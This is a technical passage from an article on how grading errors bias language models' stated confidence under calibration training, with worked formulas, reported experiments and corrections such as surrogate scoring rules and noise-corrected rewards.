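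More data removes much of the harm that random label errors do to accuracy, but it does not remove the pull toward p₀. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compared the updates that five models would receive from correct and incorrect labels. Flipping up to 30% of the labels at random left the direction of the update intact because the errors on different questions cancelled out, while flipping the same share by a common rule destroyed it. Errors in the labels for confidence do not cancel this way, because even completely random errors all pull the average label toward p₀.

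Some wrong references could affect confidence without affecting accuracy. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong reference "inactive" if the model never produces it as an answer. Every response to such a question receives a correctness reward of zero, so rewards don't differ within the group and GRPO gets no training signal from the question. Under RLCR, however, a response marked wrong receives −q², where q is its stated confidence. A response with 80% confidence gets −0.64 and one with 100% gets −1, so training reinforces the lower confidence even if both answers are right.

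### The experiment that is missing

Gupta and Joshi's survey compares 16 studies of training with grading errors. It reports their outcomes as accuracy, reward or the frequency of cheating, not as changes in stated confidence. Cai and colleagues also injected errors at known rates (f = 0.1 and n = 0.2), but scored their models by how often they solved mathematics problems. With a grader that makes errors at these rates, the best confidence to state for an answer with a 95% chance of being right would be 0.77.

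In the closest experiment on stated confidence, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to state confidences based on how consistently it answered each question. A second model was trained on the same confidences, shuffled between questions. Both reached a similar training loss on 2,000 examples, but only the model trained on the real targets gave confidences that separated right from wrong answers on new questions. This result agrees with the theory for J = 0. The experiment does not test the ordinary case of labels that are mostly right, and its shuffled targets were percentages instead of right-or-wrong labels.

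Laya's result may not fully apply to reinforcement learning on stated confidence. Laya's training adjusts each probability directly and by small amounts. A language model's confidence is a number sampled as text, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* finds that these numbers concentrate on a few values even after calibration training. Training can reinforce only the values that the model samples. If the model almost always writes 90%, 95% or 99%, a grader that makes 86% the best confidence may lower its stated confidence only to 90%. Confidence would then fall in jumps, and by less than the formula predicts.

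Researchers could test this directly by training models with RLCR, flipping the grader's verdicts at known rates as Rad and colleagues did, and comparing the stated confidences with accurate labels. It would be especially informative to compare two graders with J = 0.8, one that rejects 20% of correct answers and one that accepts 20% of wrong answers. For answers with a 95% chance of being right, the formula predicts a confidence of 0.76 with the strict grader and 0.96 with the lenient one. For answers with a 5% chance, it predicts 0.04 and 0.24. If confidence instead fell by the same amount under both graders, the cause would have to be something other than the shift in the best-rewarded confidence.

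## Can a calibration test reveal the problem?

A calibration test cannot reveal the effect of grading errors if it uses the same grader as training. Suppose a model has fully adapted to the strict grader from the earlier examples, which accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. The model states 76% confidence for answers that are right 95% of the time. The grader accepts 76% of those answers, so the measured calibration error is zero, while the true error is 0.19. To detect the true error, someone has to check answers in a way that does not repeat the grader's mistakes, usually by hand.

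### Testing with the training grader

A model that honestly states 95% does worse on this test. Its measured calibration error is 0.19, and its Brier score is 0.218, compared with 0.182 for the model that states 76%. With correct labels, the honest model has the better Brier score, 0.048 compared with 0.083. A developer who relied on the grader would pick the wrong model. The measured accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because it is also 76% and makes the low confidence look justified.

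Hanada and Futami (2026) show in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that, when error rates are fixed, a larger test set generally does not remove the bias, and averaging several annotators or taking a majority vote may not remove it either. For example, a majority of three independent strict graders would accept 89.6% of correct answers and almost no wrong ones. Judged by those labels, the best confidence for an answer with a 95% chance of being right would be 85%, which is still 10 points too low. If all three graders made the same mistakes, voting would not reduce the bias.

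Damani and colleagues used exact match both to train and to test their HotpotQA model, so its ECE of 0.03 shows only that its confidence matches how often exact match accepts its answers. The ECE was much higher on their six other question sets, but both the questions and the grader had changed, so the results do not show how much each change contributed.

Even a different grader can repeat the training grader's mistakes, particularly if both rely on the same reference answers. Feng and colleagues found 26 factually correct answers in their development data that the dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong. Language-model judges with access only to the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3 out of 1.

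ECE can also fail to show a change in confidence when the test labels are accurate. In Khan and Misri's experiment, 10% random label noise moved Laya from overconfident to underconfident, and ECE did not show the change. Average confidence minus accuracy, reported with its sign, would show it.

Opposite errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a mathematics checker rejects 10% of correct answers, and a set of software tests accepts 10% of wrong programs, with no other errors. When a fully adapted model states 50%, its mathematics answers are right 56% of the time and its programs 44%. If the bin contains equal numbers of each, it has no gap between confidence and accuracy, so each subject needs its own calibration test.

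### When the labels reverse the result

In the pilot mentioned earlier, Feng and colleagues tested whether wrong labels could lead a developer to choose a worse way of reporting confidence. Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed version of Qwen3-8B, answered short questions from three datasets and stated the probability that each answer was correct. A developer can use that probability as it is or adjust it with a curve fitted to labelled answers. The study included two standard adjustments. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a rising series of steps. Another option was to give every answer the same confidence.

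For each of the six combinations of model and dataset, the researchers used exact match to fit the adjustments on 107 questions and to choose the option with the best Brier score on another 48. The best option under exact match was an adjusted confidence in four combinations and a constant in the other two. The researchers fixed every prediction before human annotators labelled the answers to 90 further questions. The annotators judged 141 answers to be correct or incorrect, and most of the rest were refusals.

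When exact match supplied the labels for these 141 answers, the options chosen with exact match had a Brier score 0.239 better than the model's unadjusted confidence. With human labels, their score was 0.103 worse than the unadjusted confidence (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166), even though the answers and confidences were the same. Using either annotator's labels throughout gave a similar result, as did counting refusals as failures.

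Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so the measured accuracy was 48% when the true figure was 82%. Fitting confidence to such labels lowers that confidence for the same reason that training on them does.

### Why missed answers favour lower confidence

A short identity gives the exact effect of any set of grading errors on a Brier comparison. Let a and b be the confidences that two methods assign to the same answer, and let c be the label. The difference between their Brier scores is

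(a − c)² − (b − c)² = a² − b² − 2c(a − b).

Only the last term depends on the label. If the true label is y and the grader's label is s, replacing y with s changes the difference by

−2(a − b)(s − y).

The change in the whole comparison is the average of this quantity over all answers. A negative change favours the method that states a.

In one case from the study, the model answered correctly with a confidence of 1.00, and isotonic regression lowered this to 0.72. With the true label, the adjustment worsens the Brier score from a perfect 0 to 0.078. Exact match marked the answer wrong, and with that label the adjustment appears to improve the score from 1 to 0.518, a gain of 0.482. The wrong label therefore shifts the comparison by 0.56 in favor of the adjusted confidence, as the identity predicts: −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1) = −0.56.

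A grading error doesn't affect the comparison if both methods state the same confidence. Otherwise, rejecting a correct answer favours the method with lower confidence, and accepting a wrong answer favours the one with higher confidence. Exact match rejected 48 correct answers among the 141 and accepted no wrong ones. The two comparisons on the 141 answers differ by 0.342, so the identity implies that the chosen methods were on average about 50 points less confident than the model itself on those 48 answers.

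A grader's overall error rate is therefore not enough to tell whether it will mislead a comparison. Feng and colleagues also examined a language-model judge that graded on a five-point scale, in 48 comparisons between methods on overlapping groups of answers. The judge's consistent errors pushed the result away from the one human labels gave in 29 comparisons with one underlying model and 21 with another. Averaging repeated runs of a judge reduces its random variation but not these consistent errors.

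### Correct answers withheld

Lower confidence matters most when a system withholds answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. The table compares the methods chosen with exact match against the model's unadjusted confidence, per 100 answers. The last column adds 1 for each accepted correct answer and subtracts a penalty for each accepted wrong one. The penalty is set so that accepting an answer whose probability of being correct equals the threshold breaks even on average. At a threshold of 0.8, the penalty is 4.

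| Threshold | Fewer correct answers accepted | More wrong answers rejected | Net change in value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.4 | 2.8 | −25.5 (−34.7 to −16.1) |
| 0.8 | 57.4 | 7.8 | −26.2 (−46.4 to −1.5) |
| 0.9 | 56.7 | 7.8 | +13.5 (−26.8 to +61.7) |

At a threshold of 0.8, the system would withhold 81 more of the 115 correct answers to stop 11 more wrong ones. The result at 0.9 is inconclusive because it depends on 19 answers with an unadjusted confidence of exactly 0.9. Excluding them changes the net value from +13.5 to −1.4.

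Most of this loss comes from confidence being too low overall, rather than from a worse ranking of the answers. When Feng and colleagues moved the thresholds so that both approaches accepted about the same number of answers, the chosen methods accepted 17 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the unadjusted confidence. A developer could recover much of the loss by lowering the threshold, but would need accurate labels to know how far to lower it.

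The reversal was weaker when the researchers repeated the study with 255 new questions and chose one method for all six combinations. Exact match again favoured isotonic regression, by 0.121. Human labels for 144 test answers favoured the unadjusted confidence by only 0.017, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.060. The interval excluded zero only when they counted 32 refusals as failures. The identity holds exactly in both studies, but the evidence that grading errors lead to a substantially worse choice comes mainly from the small first study.

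Fitting confidence to imperfect labels can still improve it. Qwen3-8B rated the 998 EVOUNA answers from the comparison of graders, and its ratings were mostly 0 or 1. Feng and colleagues then adjusted the ratings using the dataset's own reference-based labels. Measured against human labels, this lowered the Brier score from about 0.25 to 0.21. The original ratings were probably so extreme that moderating them helped despite errors in the labels.

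### Rankings of uncertainty methods

Grading errors also affect research that compares ways of estimating a model's uncertainty. Many of these methods use the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, or measure how much its answers vary over repeated attempts, rather than asking it for a number. Researchers usually rank the methods by AUROC, using labels from an automatic grader.

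Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight uncertainty methods on four datasets and four models with seven graders. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader, partly because of answer length. A common method multiplies the probabilities of all the words, so longer answers look more uncertain. Graders based on word overlap tend to give longer answers lower scores, even when they are correct. The method therefore appears to predict mistakes when it is partly predicting length. Using an answer's length as its uncertainty score was competitive with real methods under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but it came last under language-model judges.

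If a grader's errors are unrelated to confidence among correct answers and among wrong ones, they do not change the order of the methods. The formula that Santilli and colleagues derive for this case simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (A + B − 1)(true AUROC − 0.5),

where A is the share of accepted answers that are right and B is the share of rejected answers that are wrong. As long as A + B is more than 1, every method moves toward 0.5 by the same proportion. With the strict grader and a model that is right 60% of the time, A is 0.98 and B is 0.77, so a true AUROC of 0.81 appears as 0.73.

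Training a model on a grader's verdicts can break this condition, because the model may learn to predict the grader's errors. In the earlier example, the model recognises the 10% of questions with wrong references. If it states 0 on those and 0.90 on the rest, its AUROC is 0.76 by the grader's labels. Its AUROC against the truth is 0.50, because all its answers are equally likely to be right.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows how much researchers can change a method's ranking by choosing the grader. When the researchers averaged the results from several language-model judges, perplexity, which measures how improbable the words of an answer are on average, ranked among the three best methods in 12.5% of comparisons. When they instead chose the grader most favourable to perplexity each time, it ranked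 in the top three in 44%. With the same kind of selection, a method based on the least probable word fragment rose from 12.5% to 50%.

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging over several judges with different models and instructions. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC could reach 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than ten reduced it little further. As with voting, averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share.

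### Checking answers by hand

The most direct test compares stated confidence with hand-checked correctness. If a model states about 76% confidence on 100 randomly chosen answers and 95 are right, the standard error of the share of correct answers is about 2 points. A 19-point gap would be obvious from even 30 answers. Detecting small shifts, or estimating the gap separately for several subjects, takes many more.

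The sample must include answers that the grader accepted as well as ones it rejected. Checking only rejections can reveal missed correct answers but says nothing about f, so it would miss the main fault of a lenient grader. Suppose the grader accepts 488 out of 1,000 answers, and someone checks 100 randomly chosen answers from each group. They find that 98 of the accepted answers and 23 of the rejected ones are right. Scaling up gives these estimates for the full set:

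| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 478 | 10 |
| Rejected | 118 | 394 |

The false-negative rate n is then 118/596, or about 20%, and the false-positive rate f is 10/404, or about 2%. The estimate of f depends on only two wrong answers in the checked sample, so the true value could plausibly be as high as 8%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how this uncertainty affects an estimate of true accuracy. If the strict grader accepts 48.8% of a very large test set, and its error rates are estimated by hand-checking 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the estimated accuracy is 60%, plus or minus about 6 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from n, so any extra checking should focus on correct answers. Lee and colleagues suggest checking about ten answers of each kind first, then using the results to decide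 how to divide the rest.

Annotators' instructions determine which errors they can find. Santilli and colleagues asked people whether an answer meant the same as the reference, and told them not to use their own knowledge. This reveals mistakes in the comparison but not errors in the reference itself. Feng and colleagues hid the references and had annotators look up the facts, which can reveal both kinds of error.

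Answers on which several graders disagree are a good place to look for bad references. Ielanskyi and colleagues read the 15 most disputed items from TriviaQA and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. For the question of what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, the reference was "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged copy of "wild cat". But disputed answers are a poor basis for estimating f and n, because they are not typical and people also find them harder to judge. In the main human check by Feng and colleagues, agreement between annotators was 0.74 overall, 0.85 on randomly chosen answers and 0.50 on disputed ones.

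### Looking for a ceiling on confidence

A quicker check is to ask questions that the model almost certainly gets right. A model fully adapted to the strict grader would state at most 80% confidence, even when asked for the capital of France, and the difficulty of the question couldn't explain that ceiling. With the lenient grader, the model would state at least about 20%, even for a hopeless guess.

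A ceiling does not prove label noise, because some models rarely state 100% for other reasons. Asking the same questions before and after confidence training can help show whether training introduced the ceiling. Noise may also be present without a ceiling. Easy questions often have short answers that graders seldom reject, so the model may have learned that high confidence is safe there while still hedging on other questions. The easy questions should therefore call for the kinds of answers that cause trouble in training, such as fractions or full sentences. Having the model rate the same answer in two equivalent forms is also useful. If it is less confident in 0.5 than in 1/2, it has probably learned how the grader treats the two forms.

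### Telling label noise from real uncertainty

A model that hedges because of label noise can state the same confidences and receive the same verdicts as one that is really unsure. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 30% chance. If the model adapts to the strict grader, it states 0.72 and 0.25, and the grader accepts 72% and 25% of the answers. A weaker model whose answers have a 72% or 25% chance of being right would produce the same numbers with a perfect grader. The table also includes a third model, which gives the same answers as the first but always states the strict grader's average acceptance rate as its confidence.

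| Model | Stated confidence | ECE by grader | ECE by hand | AUROC by grader | AUROC by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the strict grader | 0.72 or 0.25 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Really unsure, with a perfect grader | 0.72 or 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Constant, with the strict grader | 0.49 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Measuring calibration against hand-checked answers separates label noise from real uncertainty, because confidence that reflects real uncertainty matches the share of answers that are right. ECE does not distinguish the adapted model from the constant one, since both state confidence that is 11 points too low on average. AUROC does, because the adapted model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones well. Very easy and very hard questions also distinguish them, because the constant model would state the same confidence on both.

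Good ranking with poor calibration can have other causes, such as training that stopped too early. If the cause is label noise with fixed error rates, a plot of the hand-checked share of right answers (p) against stated confidence (q) should follow the line p = (q − f)/J. For the strict grader, this line runs from 0% right at a confidence of 0.02 to 100% right at 0.80. If the measured error rates are far too small to explain the miscalibration, the cause is probably something else. If the points for different subjects or answer formats fall on different lines, the error rates probably vary between them.

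## Can the score be corrected for known error rates?

If a grader's error rates are fixed and known, a developer can undo their effect on confidence, either after training or in the score. The corrections below all reverse the formula m = f + Jp. They remove the bias but not the randomness of the labels, and a wrong estimate of the error rates can turn hedged confidence into false certainty. Researchers have tested these corrections on weather forecasts, image classifiers, human forecasters and mathematics training.

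### Rescaling the stated confidence

A model that has fully adapted to its grader states q = m, so the true chance is

p = (q − f)/J.

With the strict grader from the earlier examples (f = 0.02, n = 0.20, J = 0.78), a stated 0.76 becomes (0.76 − 0.02)/0.78 = 0.95. A stated confidence above 0.80 gives a result above 1, and one below 0.02 gives a negative result. The developer replaces these with 1 and 0.

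Rescaling needs no retraining, and the developer can redo it with better estimates of f and n. But it assumes that the model has finished adapting to the grader. If training stops early and the model still states 0.85 for answers with a 95% chance of being right, the formula gives 1.06, which is capped at 1. A confidence that was 10 points too low is then 5 points too high. A calibration test with the training grader can check this assumption by showing whether stated confidence matches the grader's acceptance rate.

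### Replacing the label

A developer can instead correct the labels during training. Write z for the grader's verdict, which is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The corrected label is

ẑ = (z − f)/J.

With the strict grader, an accepted answer gets a label of 1.256 and a rejected one gets −0.026. These labels average to the true values, even though neither label is itself 0 or 1. A correct answer gets 0.80 × 1.256 − 0.20 × 0.026 = 1 on average, and a wrong one gets 0.02 × 1.256 − 0.98 × 0.026 = 0.

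Using ẑ in the squared error (q − ẑ)² makes q = p the best confidence, but it causes a problem in RLCR, which also rewards correctness. The spread of the corrected labels adds an average penalty of n(1 − n)/J² = 0.26 for right answers and f(1 − f)/J² = 0.03 for wrong ones. The expected reward for a model that reports q = p becomes p² − 0.23p − 0.03. An answer that is certain to be wrong then earns more than a real attempt with less than a 23% chance of being right.

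### The surrogate scoring rule

The surrogate scoring rule of Liu and Chen avoids this problem because it corrects the whole score instead of the label inside it. They credit the formula to a 2013 paper on learning with noisy labels by Natarajan, Dhillon, Ravikumar and Tewari. Let S(q, 1) be the ordinary score for a right answer and S(q, 0) the score for a wrong one. The corrected score is

- [(1 − f)S(q, 1) − nS(q, 0)]/J if the grader accepts the answer
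- [(1 − n)S(q, 0) − fS(q, 1)]/J if the grader rejects it.

To see that this works, suppose the answer is right. The grader accepts it with probability 1 − n and rejects it with probability n. In the average, S(q, 0) appears once with −n(1 − n) and once with +n(1 − n), so it drops out. The multiplier of S(q, 1) is

[(1 − n)(1 − f) − nf]/J = (1 − f − n)/J = 1.

The average corrected score is therefore S(q, 1), the score an accurate label would give. If the answer is wrong, the same steps, with acceptance probability f, give S(q, 0). The expected corrected score equals the clean score for every q, so any strictly proper rule stays strictly proper after the correction.

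The table applies the rule to the Brier score, where lower is better, for an answer with a 95% chance of being right under the strict grader.

| Stated confidence | Uncorrected average | Corrected score if accepted | Corrected score if rejected | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.182 | −0.076 | 0.591 | 0.084 |
| 0.95 | 0.218 | −0.228 | 0.926 | 0.048 |

The hedged 0.76 has a better average score than the honest 0.95 until the correction is applied. The correction gives each the average it would get from a perfect grader, which is better for 0.95.

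The RLCR reward, c − (q − c)², equals q(2c − q) when c is 0 or 1. Replacing c with the corrected label ẑ gives q(2ẑ − q), whose expected value is p² − (q − p)². A response with zero confidence always earns zero, while a sincere attempt with q = p earns p² on average, so the corrected reward still protects against deliberately wrong answers.

A related method leaves the verdict alone and transforms the model's stated confidence q, scoring f + Jq against z. The best value of f + Jq is m, so the best confidence is again q = p. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* uses this idea to train image classifiers, adding a layer that imitates the label errors during training and is removed afterwards. For the Brier score, the slope with respect to q is J² times the surrogate rule's slope, whatever the verdict, so the two methods differ only in the size of their steps. For the log score,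 the transformation is safer because the surrogate version's reward for an accepted answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 1 whenever n is above zero, so a lucky run of acceptances could push a model toward certainty.

### The same correction in weather forecasting

The statistician Christopher Ferro reached the same formula in 2017 for forecasts that meteorologists check against faulty observations. He started from the requirement that, for any given truth, the corrected score must average to the score that the truth would give. His corrected Brier score is

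(q − z)² + r[(q − z)² − (q − 1 + z)²]/J,

where r is n if the observation records the event and f if it does not. For z = 1 this is S(q, 1) + n[S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)]/J. Since J + n = 1 − f, it equals the surrogate score for an accepted answer, and the case z = 0 works the same way.

In *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, Naveau and Bessac (2018) propose an alternative that averages the ordinary score over what the truth might be, given the observation. They prove that it has the same mean and a variance that is never higher. But it requires the probability of the event before the observation, which is a serious drawback for training confidence. Suppose a developer uses a model's overall accuracy of 60% as that probability for every question. Under the strict grader, an accepted answer then counts as 98% likely to be right and a rejected one as 23% likely.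 The best confidence for an answer with a 95% chance of being right is 0.761 × 0.98 + 0.239 × 0.23 = 0.80, so most of the hedging returns.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), including Ferro, used a version of Ferro's correction in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*. They compared two AI weather models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with the physics-based forecasts of the European weather centre ECMWF for 2022. Two standard datasets differed on when records were broken. ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, contained 622,799 record-breaking cases. HRES-fc0, the starting state of the centre's high-resolution forecast, contained 795,818, and only 317,268 cases appeared in both. If ERA5 is the truth, HRES-fc0 has a false-negative rate of 49%.

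The choice of label dataset changed the models' ranking. For records three days ahead, the AI models' Brier scores were 21% to 24% better than the physics-based model's with HRES-fc0 labels, but the physics-based model did better with ERA5 labels.

Ferro's simple correction does not suit this problem because it assumes that, once the truth is known, observation errors are unrelated to the forecast. A small temperature error can change whether a case close to the record counts as breaking it, and forecasters are also least sure about close cases. The AI models had also learned from HRES-fc0, and they gave higher probabilities than the physics-based model to records that appear only in that dataset. A language model trained on a grader's verdicts could similarly break the assumption by learning to predict the grader's mistakes.

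Wessel and colleagues therefore estimated separate error rates for ten bands of forecast probability. Correcting with these rates gives an unbiased estimate of the true score, but the corrected score is no longer proper, because a forecaster can change the correction by changing the forecast. The corrected score may be suitable for comparing finished models, but training on it would be risky.

The corrected scores favoured the AI models whichever dataset was treated as the truth. This is hard to explain when ERA5 is the truth, because the corrected scores against HRES-fc0 should then estimate the scores ERA5 gives directly, and at the highest thresholds those favoured the physics-based model. The researchers pooled error rates over all locations, which may have distorted the correction because the datasets disagree most over mountains and coasts. They also warn that corrected scores are unreliable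 when J is below 0.05. Better evidence for the AI models comes from a test against 5,778 weather stations, which needed no correction. For forecasts of records three days ahead, WeatherNext2's Brier score was 10% better than the physics-based model's.

### Temperature scaling with noisy labels

Label errors distort the choice of temperature in temperature scaling, and *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* gives a method to correct for them. The method groups examples by confidence and measures the share of predictions in each group that match their labels. It then subtracts f from this share, divides by J, limits the result to between 0 and 1, and picks the temperature that brings average confidence closest to the corrected shares. If errors switch a share ε of labels at random to one of the other k − 1 classes, n is ε and f is ε/(k − 1).

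The correction needs only the average for each group, so it doesn't require identifying which individual labels are wrong. The table shows the ECE in percent, measured against the original labels, after a known 20% of the labels used to choose the temperature were replaced at random. The ResNet-50 classifiers were trained on unaltered labels.

| Medical images | No adjustment | Noisy labels, uncorrected | Noisy labels, corrected | Unaltered labels |
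|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.5 | 11.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Skin lesions | 1.7 | 16.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Colon tissue | 11.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Ordinary temperature scaling made calibration worse in all three cases. The label noise lowered the apparent accuracy, so the classifiers looked overconfident and the method softened their probabilities too much. The corrected version came close to the result with unaltered labels.

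The researchers then also trained the classifiers on noisy labels and estimated the error rates during training. Correcting with these estimates gave a lower ECE than no correction in 10 of 12 cases, across four datasets and three noise levels. Both failures involved the full chest X-ray collection. With 5% noise, the ECE there was 12.9% using the estimated rates, 5.7% using ordinary temperature scaling, and 4.3% using the true rates. More than 60% of those images show no disease, and methods for estimating error rates generally assume that classes are about equally common. On a more balanced selection of the X-rays, the estimated correction helped at every noise level. The failures therefore came from poor estimates of the error rates rather than from the correction itself.

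### Corrections in reinforcement learning

Cai and colleagues applied two corrections to training with a plain correctness reward. Their *backward correction* replaces the verdict with ẑ. Their *forward correction* multiplies each response's update by n if the grader accepts the response and by n − 1 if it rejects it. With the rates in their main test (f = 0.1, n = 0.2), these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J, for a wrong one. On average, training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, which raises the probability of right ones. The forward correction requires only n, but its weights do not depend on stated confidence, so it cannot replace a corrected confidence score.

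To estimate n during training, Cai and colleagues sent a random 10% of rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model trained to recognise correct answers that rule-based checkers miss. They multiplied the number TinyV judged correct by 10 to estimate how many correct answers had been rejected, then divided by the estimated total of correct answers, assuming that all accepted answers were right. Suppose the strict grader accepts 488 out of 1,000 answers and rejects 512. If TinyV rechecks 51 of the rejected answers and finds 12 correct, the estimate is 120/(120 + 488), or 19.7%. A moving average lets the estimate follow changes in the model, but any mistakes TinyV makes directly affect the estimate.

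The table shows the average share of problems solved on six mathematics tests. "Recheck only" gives rewards to overturned answers without correcting the updates.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Recheck only | Recheck and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
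| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction improved on the rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. In another test, the grader accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on format. Uncorrected training lowered the smaller Qwen model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. Both corrections used only average error rates, so they can improve accuracy even when error rates vary by answer.

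Correcting with an average error rate would not restore the model's confidence if the model can tell which references are wrong. In the earlier example, every answer has a 90% chance of being right, and the model recognises the 10% of questions with wrong references. A correction with the average n of 10% makes the best-scoring confidence 0 on those questions and 1 on all the others, when it should be 0.9 on every question.

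### Why normalisation can cancel a correction

GRPO usually subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This cancels the backward correction, which only shifts and stretches the rewards. For example, if the grader accepts two responses out of four, the normalised rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −1, whether the verdicts are 1 and 0 or the corrected values 1.256 and −0.026. Cai and colleagues point out that their forward weights would cancel in the same way, so they leave out the normalisation and use a fixed or slowly changing scale.

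When error rates are fixed, even the uncorrected reward moves training in the right direction on average, so some of the improvement may come from the change in normalisation rather than the correction for noise.

A confidence reward behaves differently because the correction depends on q. For the RLCR reward R, the algebra gives

corrected reward = [R + (f + n)(q − p₀)²]/J − a constant,

where p₀ = f/(f + n) is the value toward which the grader pulls confidence. The correction adds a bonus for moving away from p₀, which exactly offsets that pull. Normalisation removes the division by J and the constant, but it cannot remove the bonus unless every response in the group states the same confidence. The cancellation that affects a binary reward therefore does not affect a confidence score.

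Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem, even with accurate labels. If two responses in a group of two give the same answer with confidences of 0.76 and 0.95, and the answer is right, the normalised rewards are −1 for 0.76 and +1 for 0.95. If the answer is wrong, the signs switch. The division removes the size of the penalty for overconfidence, so training favours the higher confidence whenever the answer has more than an even chance of being marked correct. Larger groups with mixed verdicts distort the reward less, but a corrected confidence reward should still leave out the division, as Damani and colleagues did.

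### More variation as the grader gets worse

A corrected label has the right average, but dividing by J magnifies its random variation. If an answer's chance of acceptance is m, the variance of ẑ is m(1 − m)/J². Liu and Chen show that the variance of the surrogate score also has J² in its denominator. The table gives the variance of ẑ for an answer with a 95% chance of being right, for graders with f = n.

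| Error rate in each direction | J | Variance of ẑ | Multiple of the perfect grader's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.19 | 4 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 17 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 6.0 | 127 |
| 47.5% | 0.05 | 100 | about 2,100 |

The last column also gives the number of labelled answers needed to match the precision of one accurate label. At J = 0.80 a developer can compensate with more data, but at J = 0.20 collecting enough is rarely practical. The correction restores the full incentive to state informative confidence but does not recover the information lost to grading errors. It magnifies the noise by the same factor as the incentive, so informative confidence is no easier to learn than before.

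### When the assumed error rates are wrong

Training a model on a corrected score leads to the same stated confidence as rescaling the model's confidence after training. If the developer assumes rates f′ and n′, the best confidence is (m − f′)/(1 − f′ − n′), limited to between 0 and 1. The table uses the strict grader, whose true n is 0.20, and assumes the developer knows f.

| True chance of being correct | Assumed n = 0.10 | Assumed n = 0.20 | Assumed n = 0.30 |
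|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1 |

Assuming too low an error rate leaves some of the hedging in place, but assuming too high a rate is more dangerous. With n′ = 0.30, the formula gives 1.09 for an answer with a 95% chance of being right, which is capped at 1. Every answer with at least an 87% chance of being right then appears certain, and no later adjustment can separate them. Overestimating f has a similar effect on low probabilities. If the developer assumes f = 0.10 when it is 0.02, any answer with less than a 10% chance of being right appears impossible.

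The accuracy experiments by Cai and colleagues showed a similar asymmetry. The backward correction worked well when the assumed rates were too low and got worse when they were too high. The forward correction's accuracy barely changed as the assumed n varied from 0.1 to 0.3.

Avoiding this problem takes many checked answers. If the grader rejects 20 out of 100 answers known to be correct, the 95% interval for n runs from about 12% to 28%. A stated confidence of 0.76 could then stand for anything from 0.86 to certainty. With 1,000 correct answers and the same rejection rate, the range narrows to 0.92–0.98. When the estimate of n is uncertain, a value from the lower part of its interval is safer, because leaving some hedging does less harm than creating false certainty.

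### Estimating error rates without the truth

Besides hand-checking and rechecking rejected answers, a developer can estimate error rates from how often several graders agree. Liu and Chen use the rates at which one grader accepts an answer, two both accept it, and three all accept it. They prove that these three rates determine f, n and the share of correct answers, if the developer knows whether that share is above one half.

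A model is right 60% of the time, and three independent strict graders each accept 80% of its correct answers and 2% of its wrong ones. Any one grader then accepts 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 48.8% of answers, any two both accept 38.4%, and all three accept 30.7%. A developer who already knows the 60% can use a closed-form formula to calculate from these figures how often each grader accepts a wrong answer (f = 0.02) and rejects a correct one (n = 0.20).

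The method requires graders to make their mistakes independently. If three graders use the same flawed reference answers, they also agree when they are wrong, so the formula overestimates their accuracy. Language-model judges that share references or training data are likely to have this problem.

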